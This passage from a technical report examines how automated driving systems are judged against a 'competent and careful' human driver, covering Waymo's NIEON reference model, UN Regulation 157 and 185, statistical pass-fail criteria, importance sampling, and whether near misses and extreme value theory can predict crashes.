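### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis, compares its system with a reference driver model across thousands of scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which covers urgent situations that someone else starts, such as another driver running a red light. Other tests cover faults in Waymo's own vehicle, such as a failed sensor.

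The model is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Waymo fitted its response time to recordings of human drivers who were looking at the road when the conflict began. The model responds faster when the surprising event develops faster, so it reacts sooner to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift. The simulator tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome, whereas a real driver has to choose without knowing how each would end.

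Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no such driver exists, because everybody looks away from the road at times. NIEON is a demanding standard. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues simulated real fatal crashes with NIEON in place of the driver who had to respond, and it removed 84% of the serious-injury risk. Waymo (2022) reports that its own system avoided more of the simulated fatal crashes from its service area in Chandler, Arizona, than NIEON did, and reduced the injury risk further.

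The collision avoidance tests use two metrics:

- Collisions: any contact with another road user, except when somebody hits the vehicle from behind or while it is standing still.
- Serious-injury events: collisions in which the estimated probability of a serious injury reaches a threshold. The threshold is 5% for crashes between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

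Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 safety groups by the type of conflict and the other road user involved, and also into two large groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. In every group, the system must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model. The standard is stricter in the tests with pedestrians and cyclists because the model reacts faster in them, but Kusano and colleagues do not publish the response times.

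A group of scenarios in which the model always passes, or always crashes, is no use for comparing drivers. Waymo therefore runs the model with several response times and tests whether the failure rates differ by more than chance would explain. If they do not, engineers add scenarios to the group. This check uses only the model's results, so the system's performance cannot influence it.

The published results date from December 2022 and concern the start of driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The system met the criteria for both metrics in an evaluation of more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which included a pedestrian or cyclist. The paper does not give the number of collisions for the system or the model, so readers cannot tell how much better the system did or how often an attentive driver would have crashed.

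The rule for accepting a result is more lenient than the one in Regulation 157 in one respect. Suppose the model crashes in 20 of a group's 400 scenarios and the system crashes in 20 others. The system passes, although Regulation 157 would count each of its 20 crashes as a failure because an attentive driver would have avoided them. Waymo argues that nobody could beat the model in every variation, since the model always gets the best of three manoeuvres. That is fair, but it does not justify ignoring the 20 crashes, which engineers should at least examine one by one.

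Waymo's method also does not estimate the risk that an evasive manoeuvre will cause a second crash, for instance with a vehicle in the next lane. A system that brakes or swerves harder than necessary can therefore look safer in the tests than it would be in traffic.

### What "competent and careful" can mean

Manufacturers can interpret "competent and careful human driver" without using Waymo's method or the models in Regulation 157. A 2026 proposal to amend UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the phrase as a general concept that applies whatever technology a manufacturer uses. The manufacturer has to explain how it determines this level of driving and applies the concept, taking national differences into account. It may combine several approaches, with none presumed better than the others. It has to select, process and interpret any data it uses on human drivers appropriately.

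The proposal gives examples of two kinds of approach, one based on reference drivers and the other on behaviour. A behaviour-based approach asks whether the vehicle did what good driving requires, without simulating another driver. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a scheme. Its example is an automated car that finds a free space in a busy car park and then parks across two spaces. The car hits nothing and would pass any TTC limit, but it has not parked competently.

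Reddy and colleagues' scheme is a grid. Its rows list skills that a scenario requires, such as responding to a bystander who directs traffic after a crash, and its columns list ten qualities of a good driver, including anticipation, patience and communication. Each cell contains measurements with limits, such as response time or PET, and the results add up to a score for the scenario and then for the whole system. They have not tested the scheme in simulation, and the limits are supposed to come from data on optimal driving. Somebody would still have to decide whose driving is optimal, so the behaviour-based approach still requires choosing a reference.

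The proposed guidance is flexible enough that two manufacturers could both claim to match a competent and careful driver while using standards as different as those in the table above. An approval authority would have to judge each manufacturer's standard before it could use the test results.

### Comparing the models with people

A reference driver can be tested in situations that real drivers have faced. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, ran the Regulation 157 models on recordings of everyday motorway traffic. The Fuzzy Safety Model often braked for cars that never crossed the lane line. But everyday traffic contains almost no imminent crashes, so it cannot show whether a model would avoid one.

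Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, used near-crashes instead. Their data come from SHRP2, an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. They selected 38 near-crashes in which a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver behind avoided a collision by braking. They left out drivers whose distraction had contributed to the event.

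For each event, they reconstructed the other car's path from the video and removed the real driver's braking, so that the ego vehicle continued at constant speed. They then let each model take over. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision.

| | Japanese model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked later than the real driver | 27 | 10 |
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
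| Median difference from the real driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

The Japanese model's three collisions happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. As in the worked example above, the model takes the same time to react however urgent the situation is. Of the real drivers, 63% braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, compared with 35% for the model.

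The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every collision, but in five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver. In one, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the Japanese model is neither competent nor careful in these situations and that the Fuzzy Safety Model may be too careful.

Either error can lead to a wrong verdict. If the model crashes where real drivers do not, an automated system that has the same crash will not fail under the regulation's method. If the model brakes at the first slight drift, it will already have slowed down when the other car swerves across, and it may avoid a collision that no real driver could. An automated system that ignored the drift, as a sensible person would, then fails.

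Olleja and colleagues chose only near-crashes, so every human driver in the sample had necessarily avoided a collision. A model that performed like an average attentive driver might still crash in a few of these events, because some of the real drivers may have reacted unusually quickly. This selection bias is probably small, since only three of the 685 events in the original search were crashes. The sample also leaves out drivers who steered instead of braking, and two thirds of those included were under 35, which may have made them slower to notice hazards. Thirty-eight events of one type are enough to show that the Japanese model's fixed reaction time is a problem, but not to estimate how often using the model would excuse an unsafe system on the road.

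Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed, and testing models on crashes as well as near-crashes. They mention NIEON, whose response time depends on how quickly the event develops, as an approach worth considering.

### Whether the model becomes the design

Myers and Saigol object that a reference model needs verifying before anyone can use it to verify a vehicle. The comparison with SHRP2 drivers supports their objection, because UNECE put two models into a regulation before anyone had published a test of either on near-crashes. Waymo's model has a firmer basis in human data, but Waymo chooses the response time itself and uses the result to decide whether its own system is ready. An outside body would have to repeat the evaluation to confirm that the standard is as strict as Waymo believes.

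Their other objection is that a reference model may push all developers towards the same algorithm. That risk depends on how evaluators use the model. If a system had to brake at the same moment as the model, the easiest way to pass would be to copy it, including its mistakes. Under Regulation 157, the only criterion is whether a collision happened, so a system can brake earlier or steer around the other car. Waymo's rule allows even more freedom, because a system can do worse than the model in one scenario and better in another. Olleja and colleagues also note that a system capable of more complex manoeuvres could react later than a human driver and still be safe.

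A more serious weakness is that the comparison usually begins when the danger does. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish staying out of a conflict from escaping one, and their reference model covers only escape. Suppose an automated taxi passes a row of parked vans at 50 km/h and a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. A reference driver who starts at the same speed, with the Japanese model's reaction time and braking, hits the pedestrian at 48 km/h, so the taxi's collision looks unavoidable. At 30 km/h the same driver stops more than 3 metres short. A careful person would have slowed down beside the vans, but the comparison does not penalise the taxi for failing to.

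Kusano and colleagues report a case in which the starting point affected the result. The previous software version braked lightly for a crossing pedestrian and passed close by, while a new version braked early. The new version had more simulated collisions, but its different driving also changed when the reference model began its own manoeuvre, and the system still met the criteria in that group.

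Evaluators could let the reference driver choose its own approach speed. The model would then have to include a judgement about hazards that nobody can see yet, and this judgement is much harder to measure than a reaction time.

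## The view that only many tests together can be passed or failed

Suppose an automated taxi slows to 30 km/h beside a row of parked vans and still hits a pedestrian who sprints out five metres ahead. The crash doesn't show that the taxi drives carelessly, because a careful driver would occasionally hit somebody this way too. A run without a crash proves little either, since a taxi that passes the vans at 50 km/h will hit nobody on most days. The two taxis differ in how often and how hard they hit people, and evaluators can measure that only over many runs.

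Myers and Saigol build an approval method on this idea in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*. They developed it for MUSICC, a British project that created a scenario database for approval tests. An approval would involve too many runs for people to review, so a program has to score them.

### Which failures count at once

The method still has some absolute rules. If all other road users behave reasonably, the ADS must not collide with anything or break a traffic rule. The whole system fails after a single breach, because a breach points to a flaw in the design.

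Absolute rules work badly for the rest of driving. A good driver may briefly follow too closely to avoid harsh braking, or break a traffic rule to avoid a crash that someone else is about to cause. Such runs receive a severity level instead of a pass or fail. Myers and Saigol suggest the four levels of ISO 26262, which range from cosmetic damage to life-threatening or fatal injuries.

| What the ADS should do | How a run counts |
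|---|---|
| Never cause a collision | One breach fails the system |
| Allow for unreasonable behaviour by others | Severity level, based on how bad the collision is |
| Obey traffic rules | One breach fails the system if others behave reasonably; otherwise a severity level |
| Leave reasonable safety margins | Severity level, always below that of a collision |
| Be considerate to other road users | Severity level |

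Whether a single crash fails the system depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the short gap in the cut-in example is the other driver's fault, so a crash there would only count toward a statistic. The EU's cut-in formula classes the same crash as avoidable, so the system fails outright.

### How often is too often

For each severity level, a regulator sets a tolerable rate, which is the highest number of such events per hour of driving that it will accept from any one functional scenario. Dividing by exposure, or how often the scenario occurs per hour, turns this into a limit on test results:

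acceptable share of runs = tolerable rate ÷ exposure

The evaluator then draws concrete scenarios in the proportions in which they occur on real roads, runs them, and compares the share of bad outcomes with the limit. Each limit covers events at its own severity level and anything worse. Otherwise a system could meet the limit on small safety margins because some of its near misses had become crashes.

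The table uses a tolerable rate of one severe outcome in ten million hours, and the exposures are illustrative. The last column gives the number of runs, all without a severe outcome, needed to show at the usual 95% confidence level that the system is within the limit.

| Scenario | Exposure | Acceptable share | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in | Twice an hour | 1 in 20 million | 60 million |
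| A pedestrian steps out between parked vans | Once in 100 hours | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| A driver runs a red light into the ego vehicle's path | Once in 10,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

The rarest scenario therefore needs the fewest simulated runs. An ADS is allowed to do badly in one out of a thousand runs in which another driver runs a red light, because it will seldom meet such a driver on the road.

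The tolerable rate applies to each functional scenario separately, so splitting a scenario loosens the criterion. Suppose cut-ins occur twice an hour, and someone splits them into those from the left and those from the right, each occurring once an hour. The acceptable share doubles for both kinds, and the system may cause twice as many severe cut-in crashes in total. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the list of scenarios, or by setting one total rate and dividing it among them.

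### Ten million runs without an answer

Myers and Saigol give an example of a situation that arises on most journeys. Britain has about 1.7 fatal crashes per ten million hours of driving, and from this they set the acceptable rate at one severe outcome in ten million runs. They then imagine ten million simulated runs and apply two statistical tests.

The first test is whether the results refute the assumption that the vehicle is not safe enough. A vehicle exactly at the limit would get through ten million runs without a severe outcome 37% of the time. Statisticians usually want this figure to be below 5%, so ten million such runs do not demonstrate safety. It would take 30 million, and even a vehicle twice as safe as required would have only a 22% chance of completing those without a severe outcome.

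The second test assumes that the vehicle is safe enough and looks for evidence against it. With two severe outcomes, Myers and Saigol give P = 0.18, so the results do not demonstrate danger either. That is the chance of exactly two severe outcomes. The usual test uses the chance of two or more, which is 0.26 and leads to the same conclusion. Rejecting the vehicle would take four severe outcomes, because even three, which is three times the acceptable number, gives P = 0.08.

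For any result from zero to three, a regulator that assumes the vehicle is unsafe until proven safe will refuse it, and one that assumes the vehicle is safe until proven dangerous will admit it.

Myers and Saigol suggest putting more of the runs into demanding functional scenarios, where failures are more common. Where crashes are still too rare to measure, they suggest counting less serious events, such as eroded safety margins. If a vehicle erodes its margin in one run out of 10,000, ten million runs contain about 1,000 such events, enough to estimate the rate to within about 6%. This method relies on a principle from workplace safety, that minor accidents become more or less frequent along with major ones, and is only as reliable as that relationship. Hydén's pyramid of traffic conflicts is based on a similar assumption.

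### Running the dangerous scenarios more often

Another way to measure rare events is importance sampling. The evaluator deliberately runs dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on the road, then corrects for this by giving each run a weight:

weight = how often the scenario occurs in real driving ÷ how often it occurs in the test

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is very tight, and an ADS crashes in 1% of the tight ones and never in the others. Its true crash rate is one in 100,000 cut-ins, so a test that copied real traffic would need about 100,000 runs to produce one crash. If half of the test runs are tight cut-ins instead, 1,000 runs contain 500 of them and produce about five crashes. Each tight run has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. Five crashes with that weight, divided by 1,000 runs, give the true rate of one in 100,000 with a hundredth as many runs.

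The evaluator has to know beforehand which scenarios are dangerous. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, tackle this problem in a study of cut-ins that vary only in the gap and the closing speed:

1. They take the real frequency of each combination from 414,770 cut-ins recorded in a University of Michigan field study. This gives a grid of 3,420 scenarios.
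2. They run a simple model of a human driver through the grid. Multiplying its chance of an accident by the real frequency shows which scenarios matter most, and 342 of them go into a library.
3. They run the vehicle under test 100 times to find where it behaves differently from the human model, and correct the library.
4. They estimate the accident rate from runs drawn mostly from the corrected library. One run in ten comes from outside it.

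Reaching an estimate with a 20% margin of error took 190,000 runs when copying real traffic, 2,090 with the uncorrected library, and 121 with the corrected one, including the 100 runs used to correct it. The average over 100 repetitions was also 121.

However, an "accident" in this study is any run in which the gap falls below one metre. If the ego vehicle in the cut-in example starts braking after 1.6 seconds, the gap stops shrinking at 0.9 metres, and Feng and colleagues would count an accident although the vehicles never touched. The resulting rate is therefore not directly comparable with a tolerable rate of crashes. At 95% confidence, a need for 190,000 runs implies that these accidents happen about once in 2,000 cut-ins, which is about 5,000 times as often as the severe outcomes in the ten-million-run example. The vehicle under test was a simple braking and following model, with only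 two quantities to vary. Feng and colleagues say that scenarios with many more variables remain a problem.

Importance sampling can also fail without any visible sign. If the tested vehicle has a weakness that the human model lacks, the library may leave out the scenarios that expose it. If the few runs outside the library also miss the weakness, the estimate will be too low and its margin of error misleadingly small. The 100 correcting runs are meant to reduce this risk, but they can do so only if they expose the weakness.

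### Where the exposure figures come from

The acceptable shares and the weights both depend on exposure figures, which can be wrong. In the tight cut-in example, suppose traffic is recounted and one cut-in in 200 turns out to be tight, not one in 1,000. The runs and the crashes stay the same, but every weight is five times larger, and so is the crash rate. A system that was well within the limit may now exceed it.

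Exposure is hardest to measure for the scenarios that matter most. A kind of cut-in that does not appear among 414,770 recorded ones could still make up as many as seven in a million (again at 95% confidence). An ADS that crashed every time it met one would crash 70 times as often as a limit of one in ten million allows. The data can also be unrepresentative of the place or the vehicle. Drivers in Michigan may cut in differently from drivers in Naples, and an automated taxi that keeps a long gap probably prompts more cut-ins than the human drivers in the data did.

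Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, object to crash-rate estimates for this reason. They propose measuring the share of all possible scenarios that end badly, regardless of how likely each one is. They argue that this ranks very safe vehicles in roughly the same order as crash rates would.

That may be enough to compare two systems, but it doesn't give a regulator a pass mark, because the share depends on the range of cut-ins the evaluator chooses. A vehicle that crashes only in the 76 of the 792 cut-ins where the EU formula allows a crash has a crash share of 9.6%. If the smallest gap in the set were 15 metres instead of 10, the same vehicle's share would be 7.6%.

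### A crash that engineers can repeat

Suppose an ADS crashes every time a car without lights cuts in at night in heavy rain. The other driver is behaving unreasonably, so no absolute rule applies. If one cut-in in 50 million is like this, the crash rate is well below the table's limit of one in 20 million, and the system passes even though its engineers know exactly how to make it crash.

Myers and Saigol leave it to regulators to decide whether to accept systems with known flaws. One argument for accepting them is that human drivers have flaws too, and more people die if a vehicle safer than human drivers is kept off the road. But engineers can usually investigate a crash they can repeat and fix its cause. The defect also passes only because somebody put its frequency at one in 50 million, a figure that recordings of a few hundred thousand cut-ins cannot support. A sensible compromise would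 be to use the overall rate to decide whether the vehicle may drive, while requiring the manufacturer to explain every repeatable crash and either fix its cause or justify leaving it.

Absolute rules have the opposite problem, because more testing makes a vehicle more likely to fail. A vehicle that breaks one of these rules once in ten million runs, on average, has a 63% chance of failing a test of ten million runs, but only a 1% chance of failing a test of 100,000. Unless the authority decides the number of runs and selects them, a manufacturer improves its chances of passing by testing less.

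### The European figure

The European Commission's rules give an indicative level of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour, which also applies to many situations taken together. The figure appears only in a footnote and comes from data on accidents involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers have to define their own acceptance criteria, which should also reflect the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the technology. The Commission left the figure unchanged when it amended the rules in March 2026.

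Confirming the figure on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, or almost three and a half years for a thousand vehicles driving day and night. Simulation is faster, but the figure covers all situations, so a manufacturer that tests by scenario has to divide it among the scenarios. With 100 scenarios and equal shares, cut-ins would be allowed one death in a billion hours. At two cut-ins an hour, the manufacturer would need six billion clean runs instead of the 60 million in the table. The manufacturer also needs an injury model to turn simulated collisions into expected deaths.

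Under the Commission's criteria, a system with an excellent estimated rate still fails if it hits a car in a cut-in where the formula counts the collision as avoidable.

### The global rules of 2026

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, UN Regulation No 185 and Global Technical Regulation No 26 (GTR 26). According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, their requirements are identical, and there are two because they belong to different international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for this.

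Neither regulation centres on a list of tests to pass. In March 2026 the co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that they rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on three other things, as the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* records:

- Safety management system: the manufacturer's procedures for finding and handling hazards, from development until the vehicle leaves service. The authorities audit it.
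- Safety case: a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that it must show the ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, a phrase that manufacturers can interpret in several ways.
- In-service monitoring and reporting: the manufacturer tracks the vehicles on the road and reports serious events.

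For cut-ins, a manufacturer might claim that its system handles them at least as well as a careful driver. Its argument could combine an estimated crash rate with a comparison to a reference driver. The evidence would be the simulation logs, the exposure data, and track tests showing that the simulator is credible. The authority can challenge any of these. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the authority may also require demonstrations, audits or further tests.

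A safety case can deal with the repeatable crash better than a rate can, because the authority can ask about that crash directly. But two authorities may judge the same case differently, and under the 1958 agreement an approval from the more lenient one is also valid in the other's country. To narrow such differences, the forum's working party submitted a guidance document on 13 November 2026 and has set up workshops on applying the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China is preparing a national regulation based on the draft of GTR 26, with more detailed provisions.

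Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month. But under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the regulation is adopted and takes effect six months after the notice unless more than a fifth of the 62 members of the 1958 agreement object, which would take 13 objections. The June vote was unanimous, so the regulation will probably take effect around 30 January 2027. GTR 26 has no such date for drivers or manufacturers, because each country has to bring it into its own law. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expect Canada to update its standards in the coming years. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a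 chapter on safety cases.

Monitoring can correct a bad exposure estimate, because the vehicles meet real traffic situations as often as they actually occur. But it is slow to reveal a high death rate. A thousand taxis that each drive 12 hours a day cover 4.4 million hours a year, so a fleet that exactly meets the European target would cause 0.44 deaths a year on average. Two deaths in the first year would be more than four times that average, but such a fleet would still have a 7% chance of causing at least two. An authority that wants an earlier warning has to watch for less serious events. In October 2026 the European Commission presented the drafting group with work on using near misses and risky behaviour as early indicators for this monitoring.

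## Whether near misses predict crashes

Near misses work as an early warning only if they rise and fall with crashes. Every TTC limit in a simulated test rests on this assumption, because a run without contact does no harm in itself. *What is the relation between crashes from crash databases and near-crashes*, a study of cycling, describes the link as unknown so far. Near misses might predict crashes in the sense that drivers or junctions with many near misses also have many crashes. A pass limit for single runs needs something close to a stronger claim, that a low TTC in one encounter means a crash was likely.

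### More near misses, more crashes

In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, American researchers fitted cars with sensors and cameras and recorded everyday driving. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) compares 68 crashes from these recordings with 760 near-crashes, events in which somebody had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the limits of the vehicle. Drivers with more near-crashes had more crashes, with crash frequency 23% higher for each additional near-crash. At that rate, a driver with five more near-crashes than another would have almost three times as many crashes.

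The number of near-crashes per crash varied with traffic density, road shape and surface condition, so the same number of near misses implies a different number of crashes on dry, straight roads than on wet bends. When Guo and colleagues estimated how much each factor raised the risk, they always got a lower figure from crashes and near-crashes combined than from crashes alone. One likely reason is that a drowsy driver often doesn't react at all, which produces a crash instead of a near-crash.

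Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, studied roads instead of drivers. They compared counts of hard braking by cars using Android Auto, Google's in-car software, with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 165,000 road segments in California and Virginia. Segments with more hard braking per mile had more crashes, even after they adjusted for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. Hard braking is a cruder sign of danger than TTC, but millions of cars can record it.

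The link between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia than in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking goes with 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. One Californian motorway merge has had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and drivers there brake hard over 70 times as often as on the state's average motorway. By the California estimate, that much extra braking accounts for only 9% more crashes. A ramp multiplies the expected number of crashes by about three and a half, so road layout is a much better predictor than braking.

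The braking data cover a recent month and the crash data cover a decade, so the link between them can reflect only things that change slowly, such as road layout and local driving habits. It doesn't show whether a change in near misses leads to a change in crashes, which a developer comparing two software versions needs to know.

For near misses in simulated traffic to predict crashes, the simulated drivers must also get into trouble for roughly the same reasons as real ones. *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* describes a 2008 test by the US Federal Highway Administration of a program that searches simulated traffic for conflicts. The researchers simulated the morning peak at 83 urban junctions with traffic lights and compared the conflicts with insurance claims for crashes there. Conflicts accounted for 41% of the variation in crashes between junctions, while conventional models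 that used only average daily traffic accounted for 68%.

A busy junction has more crashes and more near misses because more vehicles meet there. Counting conflicts is therefore useful only if it adds something to counting vehicles, and in this test it predicted crashes less well. The comparison was a little unfair, since the conflicts came from one simulated hour and the traffic counts from whole days. The simulation also produced too few conflicts between vehicles on crossing paths. FHWA's researchers also compared 11 pairs of junction designs and often found that one design had more conflicts while the other had more severe ones, so the count alone didn't show which was safer.

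### One close encounter

The FHWA study found about 20,000 simulated conflicts for each real crash, whereas the 100-Car study had 11 near-crashes per crash. Most of the difference probably comes from the definitions. A near-crash in the 100-Car study was an emergency, and a crash included any contact that measurably transferred energy, however slight. The FHWA program also counted much milder conflicts, and it counted only crashes that led to an insurance claim. How much researchers can infer from one near miss therefore depends on how severe an event must be to count. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* specifically supports using near-crashes of high and moderate severity in safety models.

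Even strictly defined near-crashes differ from crashes in how often drivers react. In the 100-Car data, drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. For conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but only 5 of the 14 crashes. Guo and colleagues conclude that, in a large proportion of events, whether the driver reacts determines whether a conflict ends in a crash. They still consider near-crashes suitable for studying risk factors, because they don't count the driver's reaction as a risk factor.

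That defence doesn't apply to a test of an ADS, because the test is of the reaction itself. Suppose two systems face the cut-in from the earlier sections. System A always starts braking after 1.5 seconds, so its minimum TTC is 0.76 seconds and it never hits the other car. System B starts after half a second, with a minimum TTC of 1.9 seconds, but in one cut-in out of 10,000 its detector misses the other car. B looks much safer in every run where it reacts, but only B crashes. A test of 1,000 runs would have a 90% chance of not showing the fault, and there would be no near misses to suggest it.

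Near misses can still reveal that a system reacts late or brakes weakly. System A brakes so late that it would crash in a slightly tighter cut-in, and its low TTC is a reasonable sign of that. But a low TTC doesn't measure how often a system fails to react.

There is also direct evidence that near-crashes are a biased sample. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* applied two statistical tests to the 100-Car data, and both found a severe discrepancy for near-crashes in which the driver almost hit the vehicle ahead. TTC works best as a measurement in car following, so the problem isn't limited to awkward junctions.

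### Extending the curve to zero

Some researchers try to calculate a crash rate from near misses without any crash records. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating events rarer than any in the data, such as a flood higher than any on record. Applied to TTC, it works as follows:

1. Take the smallest TTC in each encounter.
2. Keep only the encounters in which it fell below a cut-off, for example 1.5 seconds.
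3. Fit a curve that describes how quickly these encounters become rarer as TTC gets smaller.
4. Extend the curve to a TTC of zero, which means contact. This gives the chance that one close encounter ends in a crash.
5. Multiply that chance by the number of close encounters in a year.

For the usual curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, the chance in step 4 is

chance of contact = (1 + ξ*c*/σ)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>

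where *c* is the cut-off. The scale σ describes how widely the close encounters spread below the cut-off, and the shape ξ describes how quickly they run out. If ξ is negative, the curve ends at some smallest possible TTC.

Suppose ten hours of traffic at a junction contain 200 encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, and the fit gives σ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.25. The chance that one of these encounters ends in contact is then 0.0625⁴, or about 1 in 65,500. If all hours are alike, a year has 175,200 such encounters and about 2.7 expected crashes.

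The table shows what happens if the shape is slightly different and everything else stays the same.

| Shape ξ | Encounters under 1.0 s, out of 200 | Encounters under 0.5 s, out of 200 | Predicted crashes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | 45 | 4.4 | 12 |
| −0.25 | 45 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| −0.26 | 44 | 3.5 | 0.12 |

A sample of 200 encounters fixes the shape only to within about 0.05, which is too imprecise to tell these three curves apart. Yet the highest crash rate they predict is a hundred times the lowest. At a shape of −0.27, the curve would end before it reached zero, and the method would predict no crashes. A longer recording narrows the range, but the crash rate still comes from a part of the curve with no data.

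The calculation also assumes that crashes are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses. The reaction figures from the 100-Car study cast doubt on this for human drivers. The assumption is false for system B, because its recorded TTC values all lie near 1.9 seconds and its crashes have a different cause.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, applied the method to simulated traffic at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated the morning peak five times per junction with each of two traffic models. One is the Wiedemann model, a standard set of driving rules, and the other is a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic in 19 countries. They measured two-dimensional TTC, fitted the curves, and compared the predictions with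 police records for 2021 to 2023.

| Source of the prediction | Junctions where it fell within the 95% range of the police figures |
|---|---|
| Conflicts, learned model, one fit per simulated hour, then averaged | 5 of 5 |
| Conflicts, learned model, one fit to all five hours | 3 of 5 |
| Conflicts, rule-based model | 0 of 5 |
| Crashes that happened in the learned model | 0 of 5 |

The rule-based model failed because its smallest TTC values fell into separate clumps, which no smooth curve fits. Earlier studies got usable results with the same rules, but only after tuning them to recordings from the junction being studied. Such tuning is impossible for junctions that haven't been built yet, where simulation would be most useful, so Liu and colleagues kept the default settings. A second set of driving rules gave equally poor results.

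The last row is directly relevant to tests that count collisions. At the junction with the worst record, the learned model produced 27 crashes in five simulated hours, equivalent to 47,304 a year, compared with a real rate of 2.67 a year. At three other junctions it produced none. Its training data contain many near misses but hardly any crashes, so it had little chance to learn how real drivers come to crash.

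The five hits out of five are less impressive than they look, because the police recorded only 17 crashes at the five junctions in three years, which makes the ranges wide. Predicting 1.5 crashes a year for every junction, without simulating anything, would also have scored five out of five. The learned model did pick out the junction with the most crashes, which a constant guess can't do. But the predictions got worse with more data. For one junction with a real figure of one crash a year, the prediction fell from 1.79 to 0.01 when Liu and colleagues fitted a single curve to all five hours. At another, with two recorded crashes, the single curve ended at a TTC of about 0.23 seconds and so predicted no crashes.

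The published formula treats every hour of the year as a morning peak, which makes the prediction too high. It also leaves out the number of close encounters from step 5, even though the fitted curve describes single encounters, and this makes the prediction too low. Since the two errors have opposite effects, some of the agreement with the police records may be luck.

Evidence from real cars is more encouraging. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, estimated collision frequency from a 250,000-kilometre field test and found the estimates reasonable compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. The comparison covered one type of crash in human-driven traffic, and rear-end conflicts are the easiest to describe with a single number.

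In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, Åsljung and Fredriksson show that the choice of threat measure, the number used to score how close a near miss came to a crash, has a significant effect on the conclusions. In *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson compared the time left until contact with the time left until a collision becomes unavoidable, and found the second measure more robust. The brake threat number is similar to the second measure, since it passes 1 when braking can no longer prevent a collision, before the cars touch. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) applies extreme value theory to the brake threat number, using field data from Volvo cars.

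Some "crash risk" models don't extend the curve to contact. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, studied near misses at 28 sites on one road in Miami, including those with kerbs and central reservations. They use the closest encounter in each block of time, which avoids choosing a cut-off in step 2. But they define crash risk as the chance that TTC falls below a preset limit, so their model forecasts very close encounters and still depends on a chosen limit.

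### Learning what a normal gap looks like

*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) presents GSSM, a method that learns from recordings of ordinary driving how much space road users normally leave each other and treats an unusually small space as a sign of danger. GSSM trains without crash data, so the shortage of that data matters only when researchers test the method.

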